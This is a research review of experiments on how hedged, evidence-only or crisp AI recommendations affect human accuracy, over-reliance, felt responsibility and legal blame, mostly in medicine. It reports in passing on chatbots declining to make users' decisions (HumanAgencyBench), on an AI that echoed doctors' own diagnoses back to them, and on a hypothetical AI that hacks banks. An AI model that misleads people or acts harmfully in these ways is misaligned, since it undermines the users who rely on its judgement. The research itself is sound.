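When chatbots hedge in ordinary sentences, the wording seems to matter. The software blog tianpan.co (2026) summarises an experiment presented at the FAccT conference in 2024. When a model's answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed less often with wrong answers and became more accurate. An impersonal hedge like "It's not clear, but" had no significant effect. The gain in accuracy is encouraging for proponents because it means the first hedge did more than make people generally suspicious.

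A more recent paper, *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), shows that the placement of hedges matters a lot. Participants judged an AI worker's turns, some of which were wrong. In one condition the researchers, who knew which turns were wrong, added a hedge to all of those and no others. Acceptance of the wrong turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct turns barely changed.

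No real system can identify its own errors perfectly. In another condition, the researchers placed the hedges according to the AI's own measure of uncertainty, which flagged 29 wrong turns and 13 correct ones. Acceptance of the flagged wrong turns fell from 57% to 41%, a drop that was not statistically significant, and acceptance of the flagged correct turns fell from 87% to 49%. At those rates, someone who judged all 42 flagged turns would accept about five fewer errors and about five fewer correct answers, so the hedges would make them more cautious but no more accurate. Acceptance of the unflagged wrong turns rose slightly, from 56% to 62%.

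Current chatbots probably place their hedges less well than that. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews research in which language models tended to sound decisive rather than express uncertainty, and used hedging words inconsistently. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of the models' wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, so the hedges contained some information. But they scored 0.56 for telling wrong answers from right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

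*Wrong with Confidence* also tested questions that left out something needed to answer them, such as which person or thing the question was about. The models hedged their wrong answers to these questions about as often as their wrong answers to complete ones. They stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context first in only 27 of 471 attempts to answer an incomplete question. A gap in the question should be easier to detect than a fact that nobody has typed in, so the doctor is unlikely to learn from a chatbot's hedge, or the lack of one, that she should read the nurse's note.

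## Experiments that withhold the recommendation

Designers can also leave out the recommendation. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-Driven Decision Support*, Miller (2023) proposes a design he calls evaluative AI. The user picks a possible answer, or hypothesis, and the software shows the evidence for and against it. The user can then try another hypothesis, and the software never shows which one it rates highest.

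Miller's main example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It highlights the three most plausible of seven diagnoses. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and bleeding as evidence for it, and the asymmetric shape, itching and recent change of colour as evidence against it.

The proposal draws on research finding that experts usually think of a likely answer quickly and then look for evidence. Miller cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who fixated on their first idea did badly, but those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. If that holds more widely, "treat or wait" may do little good, because it gives the doctor no evidence against her first idea.

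Miller intends evaluative AI for fairly important, infrequent decisions where the person is accountable and has time to explore. He expects it to take more mental effort than a recommendation, and he concedes that people who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence too. He also says it does not help people judge how much each outcome matters to those affected. For the man with pneumonia, such a tool could set out the evidence on whether a ventilator would get him home, but not how much he would mind dying on one.

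### Weight of evidence

To build a tool of this kind, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used weight of evidence, a measure of how strongly a fact supports a hypothesis:

- weight of evidence = log (probability of the fact if the hypothesis is true / probability of the fact if it is false)

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Adding the weights to the logarithm of the starting odds gives the logarithm of the final odds.

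Suppose a doctor is considering whether a breathless patient with a fever and swollen ankles has pneumonia. In this invented example, 80% of breathless patients with pneumonia have a fever and 20% of those without it do, so a fever has a weight of log 4 = +1.39 (natural logarithm). Swollen ankles occur in 10% of those with pneumonia and 30% of those without, so their weight is log (1/3) = −1.10. The total is +0.29. If half of breathless patients have pneumonia, the starting odds are 1 and the final odds are 1.33, a probability of 57%. An evaluative tool would show the doctor the two weights, +1.39 and −1.10, and leave the conclusion to her.

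Unlike METHAD's score, these weights come with a rule for adding a new fact. If the doctor learns something that is three times as common in patients without pneumonia as in patients with it, she subtracts another 1.10. She still has to watch for double-counting, and Le and colleagues' model assumes that the facts do not overlap.

If all the hypotheses start out equally likely, a user can also recover the missing recommendation from the weights by adding up the bars for each hypothesis, because the software would have recommended the one with the largest total.

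*Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a skin-cancer tool built by the same researchers. On 140 test images, the tool was about as accurate as the ordinary image classifiers it was based on, but the researchers did not test it with users. One version presents evidence as unnamed features, such as "Feature 3", illustrated with marked-up images. A doctor would find it hard to combine a feature she cannot name with what she knows about the patient.

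### House prices

For their main experiment, Le and colleagues recruited 302 people online and asked them to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six features of each house, such as its age and location. One group also saw the model's prediction and the weights of evidence for it. A second group saw those weights but wasn't told which price they referred to. The third group used evaluative AI, which showed the weights for all three prices and no prediction.

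Participants divided 100 points among the three prices to show how likely they thought each was. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where 0 is perfect. They measured over-reliance and under-reliance by whether answers matched the model's prediction, even for participants who never saw it.

| What participants saw | Brier score | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
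|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 0.29 | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| Evidence for an unnamed price | 0.30 | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| Evidence for all three prices | 0.27 | 53.3% | 24.4% |

People who saw the evidence for all three prices made the best judgements, and they took no longer than the others. But Le and colleagues had chosen the houses so that the model was wrong about six of the 12, which gave people a lot to gain from not following it. Suppose people behaved the same way with a tool that was right in 900 of 1,000 cases. Those who saw its predictions would agree with 74 wrong ones and disagree with 160 right ones, a total of 234 mistakes. Those who saw evidence for every option would agree with 53 wrong ones and disagree with 220 right ones, a total of 273. At these rates, withholding the prediction reduces such mistakes only if the tool is wrong more than about 24% of the time.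 People might learn to trust a better tool more, however.

The participants had the same six facts as the model, so the experiment could not test whether they would use facts that the model lacked. A second experiment offers a hint. Le and colleagues asked another 95 people to explain their answers. People who saw the evidence for all three prices referred to the model's evidence more often, while people in the other two groups relied more on the house's features and their own background knowledge. The crisp recommendation gave one person a definite claim to check against the house, and they rejected it because the house was very old, which they thought the model had overlooked.

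### Incomes

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) tested the idea again, adding a group with no AI and a group that saw both a recommendation and evidence. Kornowicz asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. Participants saw 20 characteristics of each individual, such as age, education and health, and could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. The AI's recommendation was a probability, so the experiment compared evidence with a graded score, and no group saw a plain yes or no.

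| What participants saw | Brier score | Seconds per case | Characteristics mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 | 3.08 |
| AI's probability | 0.173 | 41 | 2.01 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 | 1.69 |
| AI's probability and evidence | 0.201 | 57 | 1.89 |
| Evidence only on request | 0.230 | 52 | 1.59 |

Kornowicz had predicted that people who could request evidence, the group closest to Miller's proposal, would make the best estimates. Their estimates were the least accurate on average, although the differences in accuracy among the five groups were not statistically significant. All three groups with evidence were significantly slower than people with no AI or only the probability. The groups did not differ significantly in reported mental effort.

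The last column comes from participants' descriptions of how they had decided. People without AI mentioned significantly more of the individuals' characteristics than people in any other group. This may be partly because people with AI had something else to write about. But this count is one of the few measures of attention to the particular case in this research, and it provides no evidence that withholding the recommendation increases that attention.

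The descriptions also bear slightly on responsibility. If an open output led people to treat decisions as their own, they might mention the tool less when explaining them. In fact, 38% of those who saw only the AI's probability mentioned the AI, compared with 51% of those who could request evidence. This difference was not significant either, and people can mention a tool without blaming it.

### Why the two experiments differ

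The conflict with Le and colleagues is smaller than it looks. Their successful group saw all the evidence automatically, whereas people in Kornowicz's evaluative group had to click for it, and only 57 of the 91 opened it for all four individuals. Kornowicz's group that saw the evidence for and against automatically is a fairer comparison. It had a better average score than the group that also saw the probability (0.185 against 0.201, where lower is better), a difference in the same direction as Le and colleagues found. With only four estimates from each person, Kornowicz could easily have missed a real difference of this size.

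The quality of the advice probably mattered too. Kornowicz's model was right about 15 of the 20 individuals in his sample, while the model in the housing experiment was right only half the time. According to Le and colleagues' figures, the 25% error rate of Kornowicz's model is close to the point at which withholding the prediction stops helping.

The tasks and displays also differed. Kornowicz's participants had more facts to read and more money at stake. He added written explanations because people in a pretest had not understood bar charts like those Le and colleagues used. Because he changed so many things at once, the two experiments don't show which change mattered most.

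### How much evidence people want

Two displays can produce the same accuracy but different kinds of mistakes. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present in each set. One group had no AI. Three groups saw a yes-or-no recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, either alone, with an explanation and signs of uncertainty, or with tools for exploring alternatives. A fifth group could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation.

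Accuracy did not differ significantly among the groups, so Benk and Miller looked at how much evidence people needed before they answered yes. They calculated this from the hit rate H, the share of real themes a person accepts, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of false themes the person accepts:

- threshold c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)], where Z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve

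For example, someone who accepts 60% of real themes and 10% of false ones has a threshold of 0.51. Someone who accepts 70% and 20% has a threshold of 0.16. If half the themes are real, both people are right 75% of the time, but the second accepts twice as many false themes.

All three groups that saw recommendations had lower thresholds for saying yes than people without AI, by 0.19 to 0.34. The largest drop was in the group whose recommendations came with an explanation and signs of uncertainty. People who saw evidence but no recommendation had much the same threshold as people without AI. This is good evidence that a recommendation changes how people judge a case, and that adding uncertainty to it need not undo the effect. It is less clear that the change is harmful, because people without AI were very reluctant to say yes, and in some jobs a lower threshold would be an improvement. Decisions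 also took longer when the recommendation was withheld, averaging 48.5 seconds, compared with 28.9 for a recommendation alone.

### Trials with clinicians

Doctors in an emergency rarely have the time that Miller's proposal assumes. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested 35 trauma clinicians on 12 simulated emergencies based on real injured children. The clinicians had about two minutes per case to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases they had no AI. In others, a display summarised the patient's information as it came in. In the rest, the display also gave risk estimates and recommendations at the end, and a quarter of the recommendations were wrong.

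Clinicians got about 56% of the decisions right without AI and about two thirds right with the recommendations, a significant improvement. With the summary alone, they did not do significantly better than without AI. But the difference between the two AI displays was not significant either, so the trial does not show that the recommendation was what helped. Neither display slowed clinicians down.

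Many clinicians had already answered when the recommendation appeared, and in 134 of 408 decisions they had moved on to the next case before seeing it. Some used it to check their own answer. An emergency doctor said a recommendation that differed from their own view was useful even if wrong, because "it forces me to stop and think". Twelve of the 35 ignored the recommendations, several because they thought them not nuanced enough. A crisp recommendation can therefore prompt some experts to reflect, but probably not when it agrees with them.

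In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, a case study from a Norwegian hospital, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) spent 18 months with a team developing software that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. Three clinicians used it with nine infants. The researchers interpret the system as evaluative AI, although it gave a risk score. The hospital allowed the team to show the score only after the clinicians had decided on treatment.

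At first the clinicians saw only the score. When it was 1% for an infant who slightly worried them, one of them asked what in the video had led to that score. The developers then added a graph of the estimated risk in each five-second stretch, so that clinicians could replay the parts that had raised the score. For another infant, the graph led them to notice a clenched fist, which they judged harmless without other signs.

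The eighth infant had a score of 76%, although the clinicians had concluded the risk was low. One clinician's first thought was "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and assessed the infant's movements further, and the infant did not do well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to watch the child more closely. The same clinician also said she would be accountable for the final decision, and that the graph let her judge the prediction against her own expertise.

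Here, software made an expert look harder at a case, but she did so because a fairly firm score contradicted her. The graph showed her where to look. The study had only nine infants, no comparison group and no later diagnoses, so it cannot show whether the second look led to better decisions.

### Requiring an answer first

Making people answer before they see advice can also keep them from simply accepting it. Psychologists call this and similar devices cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested requiring a first answer, imposing a 30-second wait, and providing a button for requesting the advice. These devices reduced over-reliance compared with showing a recommendation and an explanation immediately, but they disproportionately benefited people who enjoy effortful thinking. Miller notes that the devices did not significantly improve performance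 on the task and that participants liked them least.

Forcing does not always reduce bias, either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 people on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. People who have already committed to an answer may also reject good advice. Le and colleagues cite research in which radiologists who answered first made less use of an AI that was more accurate than they were.

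*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 American doctors diagnosed written cases with help from a customised version of GPT-4. Some saw the AI's opinion from the start, and others first wrote down their own. The doctors who answered first scored 75% on average before seeing any AI output and 82% afterwards. Those who saw the AI's opinion from the start scored 85%, which was not significantly different from 82%. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, however, they did significantly better than the doctors who answered first, by 8.9 percentage points. The AI alone scored 87%.

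Answering first added 57 seconds to cases that otherwise took about ten and a half minutes, but the difference was not significant. When the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions, the difference rose to 92 seconds and was significant. Some doctors still revised their first answers. Of the 43 who gave one, 14 asked the AI no further questions, but all 14 changed something after reading its opinion.

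The trial also revealed an unexpected problem. The doctors pasted their answers into the chatbot, which had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of a doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when it had received them, and 3% when it had not. The doctors who had given their diagnoses first were therefore partly getting their own views back. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) described the danger in the title of a later paper, *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. Designers could avoid it by having the software record the AI's opinion before showing the AI the doctor's.

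Answering first could plausibly help people take responsibility, since it gives them a position of their own to defend or revise. Everett and colleagues asked the doctors about enjoyment, confidence and collaboration, but do not report whether the doctors felt more responsible.

### Chatbots that hand the decision back

Chatbots can hand a decision back to the user. Meier complains that they often list arguments without reaching a verdict, but a larger test, *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025), found that many give one when users press them. The researchers tested 25 language models on six behaviours that they believe support human agency, meaning a person's capacity to shape their own future. One is deferring important decisions to the user. In each test of this behaviour, a simulated user asks the model to make a major life decision, such as whether to quit a job,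 promises to act on the answer, and gives a reason for handing over the choice, such as stress. The researchers added these reasons because models consistently declined to decide in early trials without them.

A language model, GPT-4.1, wrote 3,000 candidate tests for each behaviour and rated their quality. The researchers kept the best 2,000 and picked 500 varied ones from those. Another model, o3, marked the tested models' responses. Each response starts with 10 points and loses points for each fault on a list, with a minimum score of 0. For a different behaviour, encouraging learning, a response loses 7 points for giving a student the final answer and 4 for asking no guiding questions, so one with both faults scores 0. A tested model's score for each behaviour is its average over 500 responses, as a percentage.

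The average for deferring important decisions was 39.2%. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5%, Google's 42.5%, Meta's 30.3%, OpenAI's 26.1% and xAI's 17.8%. Models from the same company could also differ widely, with 48.8% for OpenAI's o3 and 3.5% for its GPT-4.1. Models typically expressed hesitation about making the decision, then recommended a course of action anyway. Developers have since released many newer models, which may behave differently.

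The tests involved no real person with a decision to make, so the scores describe what models write and are not evidence about users. Someone whose chatbot declines to choose might think harder, ask a friend, toss a coin or try another chatbot. The benchmark assumes that deferring supports agency, so a model would score highly even if all its users responded by tossing coins. Sturgeon and colleagues call for randomised trials of such behaviours and warn developers against treating the scores as a target. The tests also cover only a single exchange, but a real user could reply "just tell me" and get a recommendation.

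### Whether evidence can steer people

People can follow a selection of evidence as readily as they follow a recommendation. For one house in Le and colleagues' study, all the evidence for a medium price was positive and there was strong evidence against a high price. Every participant who saw this display chose "medium", but the price was high.

On average, though, the evidence seems to have influenced people less than the predictions did. Participants who saw the evidence agreed with 53.3% of the model's wrong predictions, compared with 73.9% for those who saw the predictions. Even the lower figure overstates the evidence's influence, because some people would have made the same mistakes unaided. Le and colleagues had no group without AI, so they could not measure how many people would have done so.

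The choice of options can also steer people. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model's first choice was right, but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, and the smaller gain was not significant. The paper interprets this as a sign of over-reliance. Some of the gap would arise even without over-reliance, because the pair always contains the right answer when the model's first choice is right and may not contain it otherwise. Still, a short list that omits the right answer is a problem for a doctor choosing from it.

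Evidence may also attract less suspicion than a recommendation. The trauma clinicians in Mastrianni and colleagues' trial often worried about relying too much on recommendations, but few had concerns about the summaries, which one surgical resident expected to be "pretty objective". Another resident saw that a summary could emphasise the wrong information or play down facts that nobody had entered. None of these experiments included a direct test, which would give people the same case with different selections of true facts and compare the effect with that of a recommendation.

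Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that displays should also show which information is missing. For the man with pneumonia, the screen could show "patient's current wishes: not recorded". This would give the doctor a specific reason to talk to him or to the night nurse, which neither a score nor a list of evidence does. The line would work just as well on a screen that recommends treatment.

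## Studies of who feels responsible and who is blamed

Most of the experiments on advice measured what people decided, and few asked whose decision they thought it was. No published experiment seems to have varied how definite a machine's advice was and then asked users how responsible they felt. The claim that fuzzy outputs help decision-makers take responsibility therefore rests on related research, some about users and some about the people who judge them afterwards.

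### How much of the decision is the person's

A doctor can have full formal responsibility for decisions she merely copies from a screen. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), by Douer and Meyer of Tel Aviv University, distinguishes role responsibility, which covers the duties for which an operator is accountable, from causal responsibility, which is what the operator actually contributes to the outcome.

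Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, put a number on the second. For a tool that sorts cases into two classes, with X as the person's choice and Y as the tool's output, the formula is:

- human share = H(X | Y) / H(X) = [H(X, Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. For a yes-or-no choice in which "yes" has probability p, H is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p), which is 1 when p is one half and 0 when p is 0 or 1. H(X) measures how hard it is to predict the person's choices, and H(X | Y) measures how hard it is once the tool's output is known. The ratio is the part of the choice that the tool has not determined. It is 0 if the person always does what the output implies, and 1 if the output and the choice are unrelated.

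Suppose a tool recommends treatment for 50 of 100 patients and waiting for the other 50. A doctor follows 45 of the 50 recommendations of each kind. She therefore treats 50 patients, and the entropy of her choices, H(X), is 1. Anyone who knows the recommendation can predict her choice 90% of the time, which leaves an entropy of 0.47. Her share is therefore 47%, even though she agrees with the tool in 90% of cases.

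The formula does not account for the doctor's reasons. If she overrode the tool for ten patients after talking to their nurses, her share is 47%, and it would be the same if she had picked the ten at random. A doctor who examined every patient and reached the tool's conclusion each time gets 0, as does one who accepted every output without examining anyone. The share therefore does not prove whether someone has taken responsibility.

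The same arithmetic works for fuzzy outputs. Suppose the tool scores 40 patients at 0.95, 40 at 0.05 and 20 at 0.50. The doctor follows the clear scores and, for her own reasons, treats half of the 20 in the middle. Her share of the causal responsibility is 20%. If she instead rounds 0.50 up to "treat" and treats all 20, her share falls to 0. If the tool prints "treat or wait" for every patient, her share is 100%, even if she decides by tossing a coin, because an output that never varies cannot predict her decisions. Designers can therefore give a user all the causal responsibility by building a tool that provides no information.

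The formula also misses one way of taking responsibility for a decision. A doctor might consider failed ventilation so bad that she attempts ventilation only when the score is above 0.75. If she applies that threshold consistently, her share is 0, because anyone who sees the scores can predict what she will do. Yet the threshold is her own value judgement, and she may be ready to defend it.

### Sorting rectangles

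Douer and Meyer had 60 students play factory inspectors to test whether people behave and feel as the formula predicts. Each item appeared as a rectangle. Defective items made up 40% of the total and tended to be longer. A red or green light showed how a classification system had judged the item. Participants gained a point for each correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective one. They handled 100 items with each of two systems, the first 50 mainly for practice.

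The better system was right about 87% of the time and the worse one about 69%. The researchers also varied how much the lengths of good and defective items overlapped, so that without a system some participants could have reached about 87% and others only about 69%. The calculated share in the table is for a person who makes the best possible use of both the system and the item's length. The felt share is the average of three answers about the person's own contribution.

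| Person's accuracy alone | System's accuracy | Calculated share | Measured share | Felt share (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 69% | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 69% | 87% | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 87% | 69% | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 87% | 87% | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

People judged their own contribution rather well, since the share they felt they had rose and fell with the measured share. Their behaviour generally fit the calculation closely, except in the second row. There, weak inspectors with a good system would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy its light. They should have left nearly everything to the system, but they overrated themselves and kept almost half of the decision.

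How responsible people felt depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they had contributed. If that holds elsewhere, a display that makes a tool's output look uncertain could make users feel more responsible without changing what they do.

The three questions behind the felt share are about contribution, such as whether the participant had relied more on the system than on their own ability. A separate question was whether "a human remains responsible" when aided by the system. Weak inspectors with the good system rated this 4.3 on average, although they rated their own contribution only 2.5. Douer and Meyer found the same pattern in both sets of answers after rescaling them. Still, the raw figures suggest that people can hold a human responsible for a decision to which the human added little.

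A second experiment, in which 30 students did the harder version of the task, comes closest to testing vague advice. The students used two systems that were equally good at telling defective items from good ones, but one was set to miss almost no defects. Its light was red for about 80% of items, and only 51% of those were defective, compared with 40% of all items. A red light from this system therefore meant little more than "unclear", though a green one was right 99% of the time.

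With this system the students' measured share of the decision was 85%, compared with 43% for the ordinary one, and their felt share was 4.2 compared with 2.3. This supports the responsibility claim as far as contribution goes, because people given less informative advice contributed more to the decision and felt that they did. But their ability to tell good items from bad fell from 2.0 to 1.0, on a scale where the system scored 2.3 and the students' own eyesight 1.0. They made most of the decision themselves and did no better than they would have alone. Some of the loss was due to the system, since even a perfect user of it would have reached only about 1.4.

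Most participants in both experiments were engineering undergraduates, who learned after every item whether they had been right. Their mistakes harmed no patient or customer, and nobody asked them to justify their choices. The results are good evidence about how people perceive their contribution, but weak evidence about whether they would stand by a decision that went badly.

### How people feel when advice goes wrong

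*Following wrong suggestions* (2019) asked people how they felt after a suggestion from a computer or another person had turned out badly. They felt less responsible when the suggestion came from the computer, and the effect was fairly strong. Their regret, disappointment and guilt did not differ between the two cases. A doctor might therefore feel terrible about a death and still see the decision as mostly the machine's, so researchers who ask only about guilt could miss a difference in felt responsibility. The paper notes that its scenarios may have seemed confused or unnatural, which might explain why all the emotion ratings were rather high.

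*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) tests the opposite hypothesis, that when something goes wrong, employees paired with an AI attribute more responsibility to themselves than employees paired with a colleague do. Participants imagine assessing loan applications with one or the other, then rate their own responsibility on a slider from "I am not responsible" to "I am responsible". Both papers compare a machine with a person rather than definite machine outputs with vague ones, so even a settled answer to their question would not show what happens when a machine's output changes from "treat" to "0.55 in favour".

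Having more choice may not make people feel worse about a bad result. Behavioral Scientist's *“Just Following Orders” Doesn’t Let You Off the Hook Psychologically* describes studies in which Malter, Kim and Metcalfe gave people moral dilemmas, including whom a self-driving car should kill in a crash and how to reopen the economy during the COVID-19 pandemic. People who had carried out someone else's decision felt more culpable for the deaths than people who had made the decision themselves. This is a problem for the idea that an open answer makes users feel responsible by leaving them free to choose. One possible explanation is that the people who decided could fall back on their reasons, which the people who obeyed lacked. If so, the deciders may have taken more responsibility for their choice while feeling less guilty about it.

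A hospital could also try to change how responsible its doctors feel without changing the display. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, a randomised experiment, examines how responsibility is divided when doctors diagnose with AI. Like *Check the box!*, it addresses the concern that sharing a decision makes people less careful. If sharing does have this effect, a clear rule about who is responsible for the diagnosis might do more than a decimal output to make doctors careful.

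### Vagueness as an excuse

Findings from behavioural economics run against the responsibility claim. In a 2007 experiment, Dana, Weber and Kuang let people avoid finding out how their choice would affect someone else's payment. Many chose not to know, and selfish choices became more common. Haisley and Weber reported in 2010 that people were more willing to choose an option that was worse for another person when that person's chances were ambiguous than when they were stated, because ambiguity let them believe the version of the facts that suited them.

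This could happen on a ward. Suppose moving the man with pneumonia to intensive care means two hours of phone calls at the end of a long shift. If the screen shows "treat", the doctor needs a reason not to make them. If it shows "treat or wait", she can wait and tell herself that the tool rated both options equally. A calibrated score makes that excuse harder, because 0.55 is an estimate of the patient's chances and she would have to dispute it. On this evidence, the hedge is the riskiest form of fuzzy output. But the experiments involved strangers and small sums of money, whereas a doctor has professional duties and colleagues who read the chart.

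In a study of delegation to AI published in *Nature* in 2025, people cheated more when they could give a machine vague instructions than when they had to tell it exactly what to do. This fits the idea that vagueness makes dishonesty more comfortable. However, the study varied the instructions people gave and not the machine's output, so it does not test what people do with a fuzzy output, such as a vague recommendation.

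In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), the advice does go from machine to person. Participants read a short piece of advice before a die-rolling task in which they could be dishonest. The experiment varies whether an algorithm or another participant wrote the advice and whether readers know which, but not how definite it is. An experimenter could add that comparison fairly easily by giving one group a clear suggestion and another a noncommittal one.

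Open answers may also change how advisers behave. The economist Inderst and co-authors ran an experiment in which an adviser with conflicting interests sent a message to a customer, who could pay to check the facts. When checking became cheaper, advisers treated customers worse. The researchers attribute this to "shared guilt": if the customer could have avoided the disappointment, the adviser feels less to blame for it. Makers of decision tools might likewise feel less troubled by what a display omits if it invites doctors to look for themselves, though the experiment did not study software designers.

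### What mock jurors think

Users and onlookers may see the same decision differently, so Douer and Meyer later tested people in pairs, with one working and the other observing, in *Judging One’s Own or Another Person’s Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*. For doctors, the most important onlookers are probably those who would judge them in a malpractice case.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, recruited about 2,000 American adults and analysed the answers of 1,356. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI to recommend doses. The AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose, and the doctor either accepted the advice or gave the other dose. The patient came to harm in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable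 physician could have made the same decision, and a higher rating means less risk of liability.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the study in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts rather than juries.

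| Who judged | Standard advice, accepted | Standard advice, rejected | Unusual advice, accepted | Unusual advice, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |

All four groups thought it least reasonable to reject standard advice. But a doctor who did so had both defied the AI and given an unusual dose. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of the advice. In 2020, a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if it had not. For the unusual dose, the scores were 5.09 and 3.87. The AI's recommendation therefore raised the score by 1.22 points for either dose. By 2023, the increase among Americans was 0.42 points, again for both doses. German physicians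 gave the recommendation more weight when the dose was unusual (0.76 points) than when it was standard (0.24 points, which was not statistically significant).

A crisp recommendation can therefore protect a doctor from blame if she follows it and expose her to blame if she does not. Every version of the story used a crisp recommendation, so we can only guess at the effect of a fuzzy one. A doctor who saw "treat or wait" could not have gone against the tool, but she could not cite it in her defence either. A score of 0.55 might be worse for a doctor who withheld treatment, because the patient's lawyer could tell the jury that the score favoured treatment.

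One set of experiments did include uncertainty, but it was shown to the jurors and not to the doctor. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 people cases in which a radiologist had missed an abnormality. In one case, a stroke patient had bleeding in the brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story mentioned no AI. Half did when an AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three quarters did when the AI had found it.

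Some participants were also told how often the AI was wrong. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleeding, telling participants the AI's false omission rate (the share of its "all clear" results that are mistaken) cut the proportion siding with the patient from a half to a third. Bernstein suggests that people otherwise tend to assume AI gets everything right. Disclosing a tool's error rate can therefore make onlookers more lenient towards its user. This may not be a good thing, because a careless radiologist could use the same information as an excuse.

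The radiologist's workflow also seems to matter. According to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the team reused the same hypothetical case in a further study, reported in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*. In this study, the AI correctly flagged the bleeding and the radiologist overruled it. Some of the 282 participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. Others read that the radiologist had first interpreted it alone and then again with the AI. In the first group, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% in the second.

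That drop of about 22 points occurred even though the AI's report and the radiologist's mistake were the same. Forming a view before seeing the advice suggests that the radiologist took the decision seriously, and jurors apparently gave credit for that. A hospital could ask radiologists to form a view first as easily with a crisp recommendation as with a fuzzy one.

### Who takes the blame when the machine leaves things open

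*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) did vary what a machine left for a person to decide. Participants read about an AI that told a human to make money and a human who independently decided to hack banks. They also read versions with the roles swapped. When the instruction was this open, they assigned more blame, causality and foresight to the hacker, whether human or AI. By analogy, onlookers would mainly blame the doctor for a bad choice after the output "treat or wait". The analogy is loose, because hacking a bank is plainly wrong and withholding a ventilator may not be.

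In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham ran three studies with 628 participants in all, using stories about driving, medicine and the military. People blamed agents who broke a norm more than those who did not, and it made no difference whether the agent was a person or a machine. In the third study, the more people blamed one party, the less they blamed the other. A tool that recommends the wrong treatment breaks a norm, so it may draw some blame away from its user. If the tool only lists two options, it makes no recommendation to blame, and the user may also get the blame that the tool would have taken.

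Following advice may shift only a modest amount of blame away from the decision-maker in any case. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants judged decision-makers who had followed or defied advice to act selfishly or generously. When decision-makers followed the advice, participants shifted slightly more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI (average ratings of 37.8 and 35.7 for selfish behaviour). When decision-makers defied the advice, the type of adviser made no difference. Participants also did not punish decision-makers less for following a human's advice than for following an AI's.

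### The moral crumple zone

Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Agentic AI*, summarise the anthropologist Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone", in which people hold a human accountable for the behaviour of a system that the human barely controlled. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In a self-driving car, for example, the person at the wheel may take the blame when the automation fails, which deflects blame from the manufacturer.

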